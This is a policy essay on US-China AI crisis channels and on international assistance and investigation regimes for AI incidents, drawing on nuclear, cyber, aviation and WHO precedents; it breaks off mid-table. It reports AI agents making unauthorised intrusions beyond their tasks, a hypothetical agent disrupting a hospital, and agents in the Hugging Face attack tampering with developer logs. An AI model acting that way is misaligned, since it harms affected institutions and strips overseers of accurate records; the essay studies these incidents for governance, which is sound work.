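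President Donald Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is probably harmless, but a standard message form would need to define an incident the same way in both languages.

The Chinese statement separately says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but the foreign ministry does not connect the memorandum to the AI channel. An affected government may not know at first whether it faces a company's AI agent or a military operation, so the staff of the military line and the AI channel would need to talk to each other.

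The September accounts left the working details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had pushed for the channel before the summit, described it in a speech on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased him as saying that the two countries were establishing a direct channel so that either side could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This description fits a crisis channel, but it does not mention any duty to warn. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel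 for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still called the channel "proposed".

Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and discussed AI. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The governments kept their promise of a November exchange if the leaders' conversation counts as one. It is unclear whether officials also held a working round of the dialogue.

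The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached a more specific agreement, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA, the US government's broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

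The understanding on military decisions would help a crisis channel if both sides kept to it, because a call can prevent retaliation only if a person decides whether to retaliate. But neither the September statements nor the reports from Shenzhen specify a trigger for the channel, a contact on either side or a body to run it. On this evidence, the channel was not yet as developed as the 1963 hotline, which had equipment and operators within three months of the agreement.

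### What specialists expect of it

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare breach involved the kind of unauthorised access Triolo describes, but not the serious harm Chan describes.

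Duty officers on a direct line could exchange standard notices about every significant unauthorised intrusion, as the nuclear centers do about launches, and call senior officials only about threats of serious harm. The routine notices would also give the staff practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before such a crisis comes. China's record on the military lines supports their argument, since officials who rarely use a line can easily leave it unanswered.

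Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She would want both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Her distinction is useful for sorting incidents afterwards, but it would be a poor rule for deciding when to call, because the caller often wants to know which kind of incident has happened.

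Before the two governments can use a direct line, according to Triolo, both need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, a common threshold for notifying the other side, and technical staff, perhaps at their existing AI safety bodies. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is more doubtful. He thinks the two governments can agree on little beyond the September results, because China trails the United States but believes it can catch up. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and understand the risks.

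Trump's remarks support McGuire's view. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up." A channel for brief warnings seems compatible with this attitude, but exchanges about how to test models may not be.

Trade is a more immediate threat to the channel. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American restriction on China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If the AI dialogue remains part of the economic consultations, a dispute over chips could end both. It would be safer to give the incident line its own staff and to agree that neither side will suspend it when other talks break down. China might break such a promise, but it would at least face some consequences for doing so.

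### A hospital in Chengdu

Suppose a hospital in Chengdu loses access to its patient records at two in the morning and has to turn ambulances away. Its engineers trace the intrusion to rented servers in Oregon. An American developer's AI agent caused the disruption while pursuing a harmless task, but nobody in China knows this, and the developer may not either. Officials in Beijing fear that other hospitals will be next, and by breakfast they want to know whether the United States has attacked China.

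A scholar at China's Tsinghua University has warned that other states could misread malfunctioning AI systems as deliberate attacks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security institute, has published a similar warning about cyber incidents.

The hospital should disconnect its network, and Chinese internet providers should block the servers in Oregon, whatever the cause. But the cause matters for more dangerous choices, such as breaking into those servers, retaliating against American networks or putting military units on alert. Beijing needs an answer through the channel before it makes those choices.

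Under the channel the two governments have announced, Beijing would first have to work out whom to call. Even if a trained duty officer in Washington answered, she would have to ask the cloud provider who is renting the servers, and the provider would name the developer. The developer would then have to check whether the agent is its own, which took OpenAI four days in July. She would also have to ask the American intelligence agencies whether the operation is theirs, and they may not tell her. For the first few hours, her honest answer to Beijing would probably be that she does not know.

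Beijing would learn almost nothing from a quick denial, because an attacker would send one too. It should give the most weight to messages that Chinese engineers can check and that an attacker would lose something by sending.

| What Washington could send | Would an attacker send it? | What Chinese engineers could check |
|---|---|---|
| "This was not us" | Yes, at no cost | Nothing |
| The developer's name and the agent's task | Perhaps, as a cover story | Little in the first hours |
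| The exact minute when the developer will switch the agent off | Only by giving up this operation | Whether the traffic stops at that minute |
| A list of other Chinese systems the agent has entered | Reluctantly, since it would expose other ways in | Whether those systems contain traces of the agent |

Invented figures can illustrate how much such a list could matter. Suppose Beijing at first considers an attack and an accident equally likely. It thinks an innocent American government would send an accurate list within hours in 80 per cent of cases, and an attacker in 10 per cent. If an accurate list arrives in that time, the probability of an attack falls from 50 per cent to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 per cent. A denial would leave it at 50 per cent if both kinds of government would always send one. A clever attacker might sacrifice one operation to protect a more important one. Still,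 an 11 per cent suspicion would give Beijing a reason to wait for the developer's logs, which is what the channel needs to achieve.

If Washington called Beijing about an AI incident before Beijing had traced anything, the call would be much better evidence of an accident than the same words would be afterwards. This is a reason to require governments with a direct line to notify each other immediately, as the 1971 agreement did for nuclear incidents. A government that has promised to call immediately can cite that promise to advisers who would rather wait until they know more.

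A channel might also help a state that attacks deliberately, by letting it call and blame a rogue agent, though it can already make that excuse in public. On the channel, the other side would ask it to switch off the agent and supply the list. A state that claimed an accident every few months and never did either would soon stop being believed.

The Chengdu case is also easier than the reverse, because China is the victim and wants to talk. If a Chinese developer's agent disrupted a hospital in Ohio, Washington would be the one calling Beijing, as it was in 2001 and 2023. The duty officer in Beijing could help only if the party leadership had already authorised her to confirm basic facts and ask a company to stop its agent. The Tsinghua scholar recommends joint or parallel exercises on AI scenarios. The Ohio case would be a good first exercise, because it would show whether the officer had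 that authority.

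## Assistance on request

Suppose the United States tells China within hours that an American company's agent accidentally disrupted the hospital in Chengdu. The hospital still needs its records back. China has plenty of engineers who can restore them, but Paraguay has fewer, and its government might have to ask another country for help if the same thing happened to a hospital in Asunción.

Mutual assistance is help that a state requests and directs, while intervention is action that a state takes in another state's territory or networks without that other state's consent. If Paraguay invites Estonian specialists to clean the hospital's computers and can send them home at any time, they are assisting. If they enter the same computers over the internet without Paraguay's permission, they are intervening, even if they remove the same agent in the same way.

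### The nuclear contract

Governments adopted conventions on early notification and on assistance on the same day in 1986. The NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 127 states and four international organisations as parties. The convention works like a standard contract. Two governments that have never worked together can begin at once because they have already agreed who gives the orders and who pays for broken equipment.

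Article 2 of the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law) lets a party ask any other party for help, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began in another country. The state that receives the request may refuse, but it must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. The IAEA must provide resources it has set aside for the purpose, forward the request to states that may have the needed resources and, if the requesting state wishes, coordinate the response.

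| Clause | What it provides | Does the treaty offer an opt-out? |
|---|---|---|
| Command (Article 3) | The requesting state directs the help within its territory. The helpers' own leader keeps immediate supervision of their staff and equipment | No, but the two states can agree on something else |
| Confidentiality (Article 6) | Both sides protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance | No |
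| Costs (Article 7) | Help may be free or at the requesting state's expense. A helper that considers waiving the cost must take into account where the accident began and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities | No |
| Immunities (Article 8) | The requesting state may not arrest or prosecute helpers for what they do on duty, tax them, or seize their equipment | Yes |
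| Claims (Article 10) | The requesting state does not sue the helpers, takes over claims that others bring against them, and compensates them for injuries and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct | Yes, entirely or for gross negligence |
| Disputes (Article 13) | As in the notification convention, arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year | Yes |

The opt-outs cover the clauses that the drafters expected governments to resist. Under these clauses, a state would give up legal power over foreigners on its soil, pay for their mistakes or let an outside court judge it. China, for example, rejected compulsory dispute settlement and does not apply the claims clause to gross negligence. A state that opts out of the claims clause can still ask for help, but it may then have to negotiate liability during the emergency, causing the delay that the contract is meant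 to prevent.

Most of these terms would suit an AI pact, with some changes. The immunity clause would let a foreign forensic team leave with copied government files on its laptops, because nobody could seize the laptops. Under the nuclear convention, the requesting state arranges, where it can, for contaminated equipment to be cleaned before it is returned. An AI pact would need a similar step in which the team deletes its copies while a local official watches.

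The claims clause needs more care because in an AI emergency the helper may also have caused the damage. The convention protects helpers only from claims over harm they do while helping. The IAEA's older guidelines on mutual assistance would also have shielded helpers from claims over the accident itself, although the guidelines left liability under treaties and national law intact. If a developer's agent wipes a hospital's records, sending engineers to help restore them should not shield the developer from claims over the loss.

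The guidelines allowed "appropriate regulatory use" of confidential information that a helper disclosed, while the convention allows its use only for the assistance. If OpenAI had given Australia its logs under the convention's terms, investigators who are examining whether anyone committed an offence might have been unable to use them. The stricter rule would probably speed up the release of logs. It seems acceptable for the first technical data, provided that prosecutors can still demand the same records later through the courts.

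### Teams that states register in advance

The convention requires states to tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts and equipment they could lend. Since 2000, they have been able to do so through the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). The IAEA's *Response and Assistance Network (RANET)* lists capabilities such as decontamination, measuring radiation doses and analysing soil, water and food. An official who needs a particular laboratory can therefore look up which countries have one.

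The IAEA (2016) counted 30 countries in the network when Denmark joined, and the IAEA (2023) counted 41 when Italy did. Gulf Today (2024) reported that 43 had registered by March 2024, about a third of the states in the convention. Registration does not commit a country to send help. The United Arab Emirates, for example, registered teams for radiation surveys, medical support and other tasks, but it still puts each request through its own approvals process.

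The network's published cases are mostly small. In October 2010, for example, a Mexican team inspected a radioactive caesium source, of a type that hospitals use to treat cancer, after it was recovered in San Pedro Sula, Honduras. Other typical tasks are to estimate the doses people have received, advise on treatment and find lost or stolen sources. The largest recent effort is in Ukraine, which has received equipment and other help through the network during the war. States also rehearse in a yearly exercise. In the 2019 round, according to PreventionWeb, participants spent three days practising how to report a simulated accident and request or offer help.

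None of these cases shows that foreign teams can affect the first hours of a major accident. The IAEA warns in its guidelines that outside help will probably be limited in the first day or two, so each country needs some capacity of its own. An AI agent can do a lot in that time. The break-in at the Medicare portal took about an hour. But AI specialists could work remotely. A team in Tallinn could examine a server in Asunción within minutes if Paraguay had already decided whom to trust with the passwords.

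### Two European models for cyber emergencies

The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve to lend cyber specialists. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve, which consists of private security companies under contract. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, a work programme for 2025–2027 provides €36 million, or roughly €440,000 a year for each member state. That would pay for a few response teams, but not enough for a crisis that hit many countries at once.

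National cyber authorities and EU institutions can ask for help with a serious incident. They must show that they have taken all appropriate measures themselves. They receive an answer within 48 hours. If two requests are equally urgent, a member state's request takes priority over an outsider's. The contract between the user and the company providing the help must settle liability, but the Commission, ENISA and the users bear no contractual liability for damage that the service causes to third parties. Within two months after the help ends, the user must report what worked and what it learned.

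A country outside the EU can join only if it is associated with the EU's digital funding programme under an agreement that covers the reserve, so Paraguay would have no obvious way to join. The Commission considers whether helping an associated country fits the EU's overall relations with it. The EU's member governments, meeting in the Council, must then authorise the help for up to a year at a time, and they can withdraw the authorisation at any time. Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine gained access in June 2026 and that Moldova already had it.

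ENISA has mostly helped organisations to prepare. DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026) lists 145 support services in 2025, including 75 penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), 23 exercises and only 16 standing contracts for incident response. DCOD attributes all of these services to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, but many may belong to an older support programme that ENISA was still running. Digital Watch's *ENISA takes charge of new EU Cybersecurity Reserve operations* reported that the reserve would become fully operational only at the end of 2025. The emphasis on preparation is also deliberate, since ENISA can convert unused response hours into tests and training.

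The second model uses government specialists. Lithuania leads the EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams, a defence project that began in 2018. The participating countries supply and pay their own experts, who can help any of those countries, EU bodies and partner countries. On 22 February 2022, Lithuania, Croatia, Estonia, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania activated a team at Ukraine's request. Russia invaded two days later, and the team reportedly never travelled to Ukraine. Still, the six governments had agreed to help more than four years before Ukraine gained access to the reserve.

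An AI pact could use both models. A small group of willing governments can decide quickly but has few people to send. A reserve of companies can grow with its budget, and governments do not have to lend staff they may need at home the same week. But a ministry under attack may not want a private contractor in its most sensitive systems.

Both models depend on governments being willing to ask for help. In September 2025 a ransomware attack on a supplier to the aviation industry disrupted airports in London, Brussels, Berlin, Dublin and elsewhere. CNA's *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences, auditors say* reports the European Court of Auditors' finding that none of the affected states notified ENISA or the other members. No member state has reported a "large-scale" incident since 2016, although any attack that affects two members qualifies. The auditors say that national security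 laws hinder sharing. Asking for help also shows publicly that a government cannot cope, which may deter governments as much as those laws do. An AI pact could let states make requests confidentially.

### Samples for vaccines

Poor countries have sometimes found that helping with an emergency brings them little in return. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed on an influenza framework under which companies that use the samples promise vaccines or other benefits.

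The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, extends this bargain to other diseases. States would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, and donate at least half of that. Governments have not finished the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which is meant to set the detailed terms.

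The Pandemic Agreement cannot take effect without its PABS annex. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that countries need the annex before they can sign and ratify the agreement. Governments did not finish it in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2026 and failed to agree in July. They met again in September and for two weeks in November. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they now aim to have it ready for the Assembly of May 2027, two years after they adopted the main text.

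The main dispute is about enforcement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want researchers and companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. If nobody records which companies download a sequence, WHO cannot later hold them to providing a share of their vaccines. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, reports that in September governments had not yet agreed on more basic matters: what a state must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

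An AI pact should keep its duty to warn separate from any bargain over benefits. Otherwise a long dispute about who receives which tools could delay even the contact list.

### What AI assistance would consist of

Suppose the agent in the Asunción hospital has also reached the customs system, and Paraguay's small cyber team has been awake for two days. The team could use six kinds of help.

| Help | What it would do | Who has it |
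|---|---|---|
| Forensic staff | Copy the affected machines before anyone wipes them, and find out how the agent got in | Cyber agencies in many countries, private security companies |
| Log analysis | Reconstruct what the agent did from the hospital's and customs' own records | The same agencies and companies, some AI safety institutes and research groups |
| Computing power | Run the analysis, and restart services on clean machines | Cloud providers, states with public supercomputers |
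| Defensive tools | Find and repair similar flaws in other government systems before the agent uses them | Developers of advanced models, some security companies |
| The developer's logs | Show the agent's task and every other system it entered | The developer, sometimes the cloud provider or the customer |
| Access to the model | Let specialists rerun the agent in isolation to see what it tends to try next | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |

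Paraguay could turn to dozens of countries for the first three. A registry like RANET would work well here, with entries such as "six forensic analysts, Spanish-speaking, available remotely within four hours". The computing power needed would be modest, since the records of one hospital are tiny compared with the logs that OpenAI is reviewing on thousands of processors.

Defensive tools are scarcer. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects advanced AI models to improve preparedness, threat detection and response. Unlike vaccine, software does not run out, so a developer could in principle help fifty countries as easily as five, but lack of trust limits this. A model that can find flaws in a customs system for repair can also be used to break in, and a developer may hesitate to give that ability to a government it hardly knows. It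 could instead run the model itself and send Paraguay the repairs, though Paraguay would then have to reveal its weaknesses to a foreign company.

The EU's reserve would have trouble supplying the last three kinds of help. The EU checks who ultimately owns each provider and prefers European control. A subsidiary of a foreign company can take part if the necessary expertise is otherwise likely to be unavailable and the security risk is proportionate. The reserve would have to use that exception routinely to obtain the logs and weights of American models.

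### Could incident data pay for help?

An affected state can offer evidence in return for assistance. Its servers hold traces of the agent that the developer may lack, and these remain even if the agent tampers with the developer's logs, as some agents tried to do in the Hugging Face attack. The traces could also help other countries recognise the same agent in their networks.

However, the comparison with pathogen samples is weak. Indonesia had leverage because vaccine makers needed its strain and could not get it elsewhere. A developer usually has fuller records of its agent than any victim does, and if the agent has entered a hundred networks, the data from one of them is easy to replace. Services Australia had nothing to trade in the first 83 days because it did not know about the break-in. Anyone can also copy a log file, as they can a genetic sequence, so a state loses most of its leverage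 as soon as it shares the file.

It would be better to agree on the terms of exchange in advance, because while states bargain during an emergency, every hour that one withholds its data leaves others exposed. States that share traces of an agent within a day, for example, could receive free forensic help and early access to repairs. Governments that host large developers would bear most of the cost. The nuclear convention gives some support for dividing costs this way, because under it helpers are supposed to consider where an accident began when they decide whether to charge.

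### When only one country can help

In September 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and opened the caesium source inside. Four people died. Brazil asked for foreign help under the new convention, and specialists came from several countries. The source, the clinic and the patients were all in Brazil, so the specialists needed to bring only their skills and instruments.

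Australia was in a different position after the Medicare breach. It had capable forensic staff at the Australian Signals Directorate, but an American company held the records of what the agent had been trying to do. Affected states will often be in this position, and several of the nuclear contract's terms fit it poorly.

The command clause gives the requesting state control only within its own territory, and a search of the developer's logs would take place abroad. The convention already covers a similar case, in which a state asks another to treat its injured people in foreign hospitals and the treating state coordinates the work. On the same terms, American officials or the developer would run the search and Australia would receive the results. Australia would have to trust them to report everything they found, including anything that could expose the company to claims or prosecution.

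The right to refuse is a larger problem. It does little harm when many countries can provide the same help. If Paraguay asks five governments for forensic analysts and each has an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If only one government can obtain the developer's logs, the chance of getting them is 50 per cent. It may be lower, because that government has an interest in protecting a leading domestic company.

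An AI pact should therefore treat evidence differently from other help. States could remain free to refuse requests for staff, computing power and tools. But the host state of the developer would have to make sure that the company preserves the relevant logs and answers a short list of questions by a deadline:

- Is the agent still running, and who can stop it?
- Which systems in the affected state did it enter, and when?
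- What did it copy, change or leave behind?
- Which flaws did it use?

The questions above require only answers about the affected state's own systems, not the logs themselves, which developers will say contain trade secrets and their users' private data. The host state's AI safety institute could check the answers against the logs without sending the logs abroad. The host government would need a domestic law that lets it demand the answers. Cross-border police cooperation, the existing alternative, usually takes far too long for an emergency.

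It is less clear why a host state would accept such a duty. The United States and China might accept it towards each other, since each is likely to be the affected state at some point. Paraguay has no large AI developers, so it cannot offer the same in return. Its best chance is a pact in which each party owes the duty to every other, so that a host state that wants answers from China or the EU must also answer Paraguay.

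## Joint audits and accident investigations by consent

The answers to those four questions would help Paraguay clean up its networks, but they wouldn't explain why the agent broke in or whether another copy might do the same. To find that out, someone has to examine the system, its records and the company behind it. Paraguay would also want more than the company's own account.

### Evaluation, audit and investigation

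Evaluations, audits and investigations each need different access. An evaluation tests what a system can do, an audit checks whether the developer's controls are sound, and an investigation establishes what happened in a particular event and why.

| | Question about the agent in Asunción | Access to the model | Access to records and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Can this model break into a hospital network? | Essential, preferably without the filters of the public version | Few records beyond those of the tests |
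| Audit | Would the developer's monitoring notice an agent that strayed from its task? | Useful | Safety procedures, a sample of ordinary logs, interviews with the staff who respond to alarms |
| Investigation | Why did this agent enter the hospital? | The exact version that ran | All logs of the event, interviews with the staff involved, and training records that may show whether training rewarded such behaviour |

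If a state requests the wrong examination, the findings may be accurate but unhelpful. For example, if Australia had evaluated the public version of ChatGPT after the Medicare breach, it would have learned little about an internal agent with fewer safeguards.

### Who investigates a plane crash

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents that concern several countries. Under its *Annex 13* (2024) to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the state where the accident happens opens and leads the investigation, though it may delegate all or part of the work to another state. Its investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator. The person in charge has "unrestricted control" over the wreckage, the flight recorders and all other relevant material.

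Four other states may each appoint an accredited representative: the state that registered the aircraft, the operator's state, and the states responsible for the aircraft's design and manufacture. Representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, help read out the recorders and join the meetings about causes. They can also bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. In return, they must share all relevant information they have and keep the findings confidential until the lead state agrees to release them. A state whose only connection is that its citizens died or were seriously hurt may send an expert to the site, but the expert receives only progress updates, the facts the lead state has approved for release and the final report.

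The lead state sends its draft report to the participating states, which usually have 30 days to comment. It must then either amend the draft or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comments. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible.

An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. An earlier edition applied at the time, with similar rules but 60 days for comments. Ethiopia led the investigation. The United States took part because an American company had designed and built the aircraft, and Boeing's engineers advised the American representative. Ethiopia had no laboratory that could read the flight recorders, so it sent them to French investigators. It published a preliminary report within a month but did not publish the final report until December 2022. American investigators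 complained that the final report left out their comments, which gave more weight to the crew's performance, and published the comments themselves.

Under Annex 13, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents. It must be separate from proceedings about blame or liability, and investigators may not release witness statements or cockpit recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that people who expect a prosecutor to read their statements will say less. The rule does not protect companies from prosecution. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had deceived the regulator about the 737 MAX.

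States often fail to finish these investigations. According to Centre for Aviation's *ICAO updates accident investigation framework to address conflicts of interest*, the airline association IATA found a published final report for only 48 per cent of accidents since 2018, although some of the missing reports may not have been due yet. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that cases involving suspected hostile acts, intelligence or defence make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never produce a full public report. Investigations also slow down when the lead state's own agencies may be at fault. A serious AI incident could easily involve both security matters and possible fault by the lead state's agencies.

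ICAO (2026) announced changes in March to address such conflicts of interest. *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* (ATC News, 2026) lists three options for a state with a conflict: handing the investigation to another state or a regional body, inviting ICAO or third countries to observe, and releasing verified facts early. The changes apply from November 2028, but these measures will remain optional.

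### Grounding the 737 MAX

Governments had to decide whether to let the 737 MAX keep flying long before anyone could explain the Ethiopian crash. Another 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189 people.

| Date in March 2019 | Who acted | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia | Grounded their airlines' 737 MAX aircraft |
| 11 March | United States | Told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy |
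| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, the United Kingdom, the European Union, India | Suspended flights |
| 12 March, evening | United States | Said that it had no basis for a grounding |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States a few hours later | Suspended flights, citing satellite tracking data that suggested similarities between the two crashes |
| 14 March | Japan | Suspended flights |

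Each government could ground the aircraft on its own because it controls its own airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the aircraft, knew more about it than any foreign regulator, yet was among the last to ground it. The FAA wanted evidence that linked the two crashes, while China and Indonesia thought the resemblance between them was reason enough to act. The FAA's demand for data was defensible, but the agency also had a stake in the answer, since a design fault would reflect badly on its decision to certify the aircraft. The host state of an AI developer would often be in a similar position if its safety institute had tested the model before release.

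### A review by ten regulators

The FAA then invited foreign regulators to examine its own work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had an independent American chair, Christopher Hart, and 28 other members from the FAA, NASA and the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the 737 MAX.

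The review concentrated on MCAS, an automated system that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. According to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team worked from about May to September 2019 and met three times, for four weeks in total. FAA and Boeing staff briefed the team, and it spent two weeks reading the certification documents and data that Boeing held. This was an audit in the sense used here because the members studied how Boeing and the FAA had checked the system and left the causes of the crashes to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

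JATR found that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete system. Boeing changed the design during certification but did not consistently update the safety assessments. The FAA had delegated a high proportion of the approvals to Boeing and knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether the company's checks were adequate. Because MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, the FAA board responsible for training was not fully aware of the system. JATR also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf.

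Hart adds in his covering letter that, as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, a product can meet every applicable rule and still be unsafe. This applies well to AI, so auditors of an AI developer would need to check more than whether the company had followed its own safety policy.

The FAA wrote the review's charter, which excluded the decision on when the aircraft could fly again. The members did not have to agree on their recommendations, and nobody had to adopt them. They could not assess maintenance training because none of them had the expertise. Still, the findings were harsh for a review the FAA had commissioned. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called them a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy among aviation regulators.

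The FAA had good reason to accept this embarrassment, because foreign regulators could keep the 737 MAX out of their airspace whatever the FAA decided. The United States cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020 and the EU followed two months later, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### The WHO missions to China

WHO had no comparable leverage when it sought access to Wuhan. A first joint mission visited China from 16 to 24 February 2020. Its 25 members included WHO staff and specialists from China, Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Only a few of them went to Wuhan. The team gathered useful information about the disease and China's response, but did not examine how the outbreak had begun.

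In May 2020 WHO's member states asked the Director-General to help identify the source of the COVID-19 virus. Over the summer WHO negotiated terms with Beijing under which Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies and foreign experts would review the results and build on them. The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members. The international members arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, more than a year after the first known cases, and spent half of their four weeks there in quarantine.

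The main dispute was over data on 174 patients who fell ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said that the team asked for anonymised data on each patient and received mostly summaries. Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that the foreign experts had seen the data but that Chinese law did not allow them to copy it. Experts who can view data but not copy it cannot reanalyse it later.

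The joint report of March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". On the day of its release, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the team had struggled to get raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. Fourteen governments, including the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, criticised the lack of access to original data and samples. In July, China rejected WHO's plan for a second phase, which included audits of laboratories. WHO's advisory group on the subject reported in June 2025 that China had still not supplied the genetic sequences and laboratory safety records it had requested.

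China negotiated the terms and kept the raw data, so the joint report persuaded few governments that did not already trust China. The FAA also set the terms of the 737 MAX review, but the foreign regulators it invited read the documents at Boeing, and the US government needed their approval. An AI pact based on consent would probably get more cooperation from a host state that wants something from the other members, such as permission for its developers to sell their models in those countries.

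### What the AI safety institutes test together

Ten AI safety institutes and similar bodies have belonged to an international network since 2024. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network's name used to include "AI Safety Institutes", but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

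The network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third, larger exercise on AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant in the third. Singapore led one half, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. That half used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, and participants checked the results in their own languages. Britain led the other half, in which three teams ran the same hacking tests on two models and varied settings such as the number of attempts.

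The exercise tested methods and did not judge systems. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only as A to F and states that test results and capabilities were not the main focus. This makes sense while institutes are still learning to get the same answer from the same test, but it means that no government can use the exercise to decide whether a particular product is safe. The institutes also did not examine any developer's records or question its staff.

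Some of the results would still help investigators. The two AI models the institutes used as judges disagreed with human reviewers about roughly a quarter of the agents' runs, and in most languages the AI judges were more lenient. UK AISI also reports that 13 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks the models failed involved faults in the test machines. A government that didn't know this could conclude that a model is less dangerous than it is.

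### Six days at OpenAI

The closest thing AI has to an accident investigation is METR and Redwood Research's work on the Hugging Face attack. METR had already proposed such investigations in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wanted independent researchers to establish what drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training produced it, work that could take weeks or months. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three were able to do in six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits.

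| What METR said an investigation needs | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Every model involved, to see whether it repeats the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and locked away the internal model behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning. They covered slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message channel |
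| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Earlier incidents during training were out of scope |

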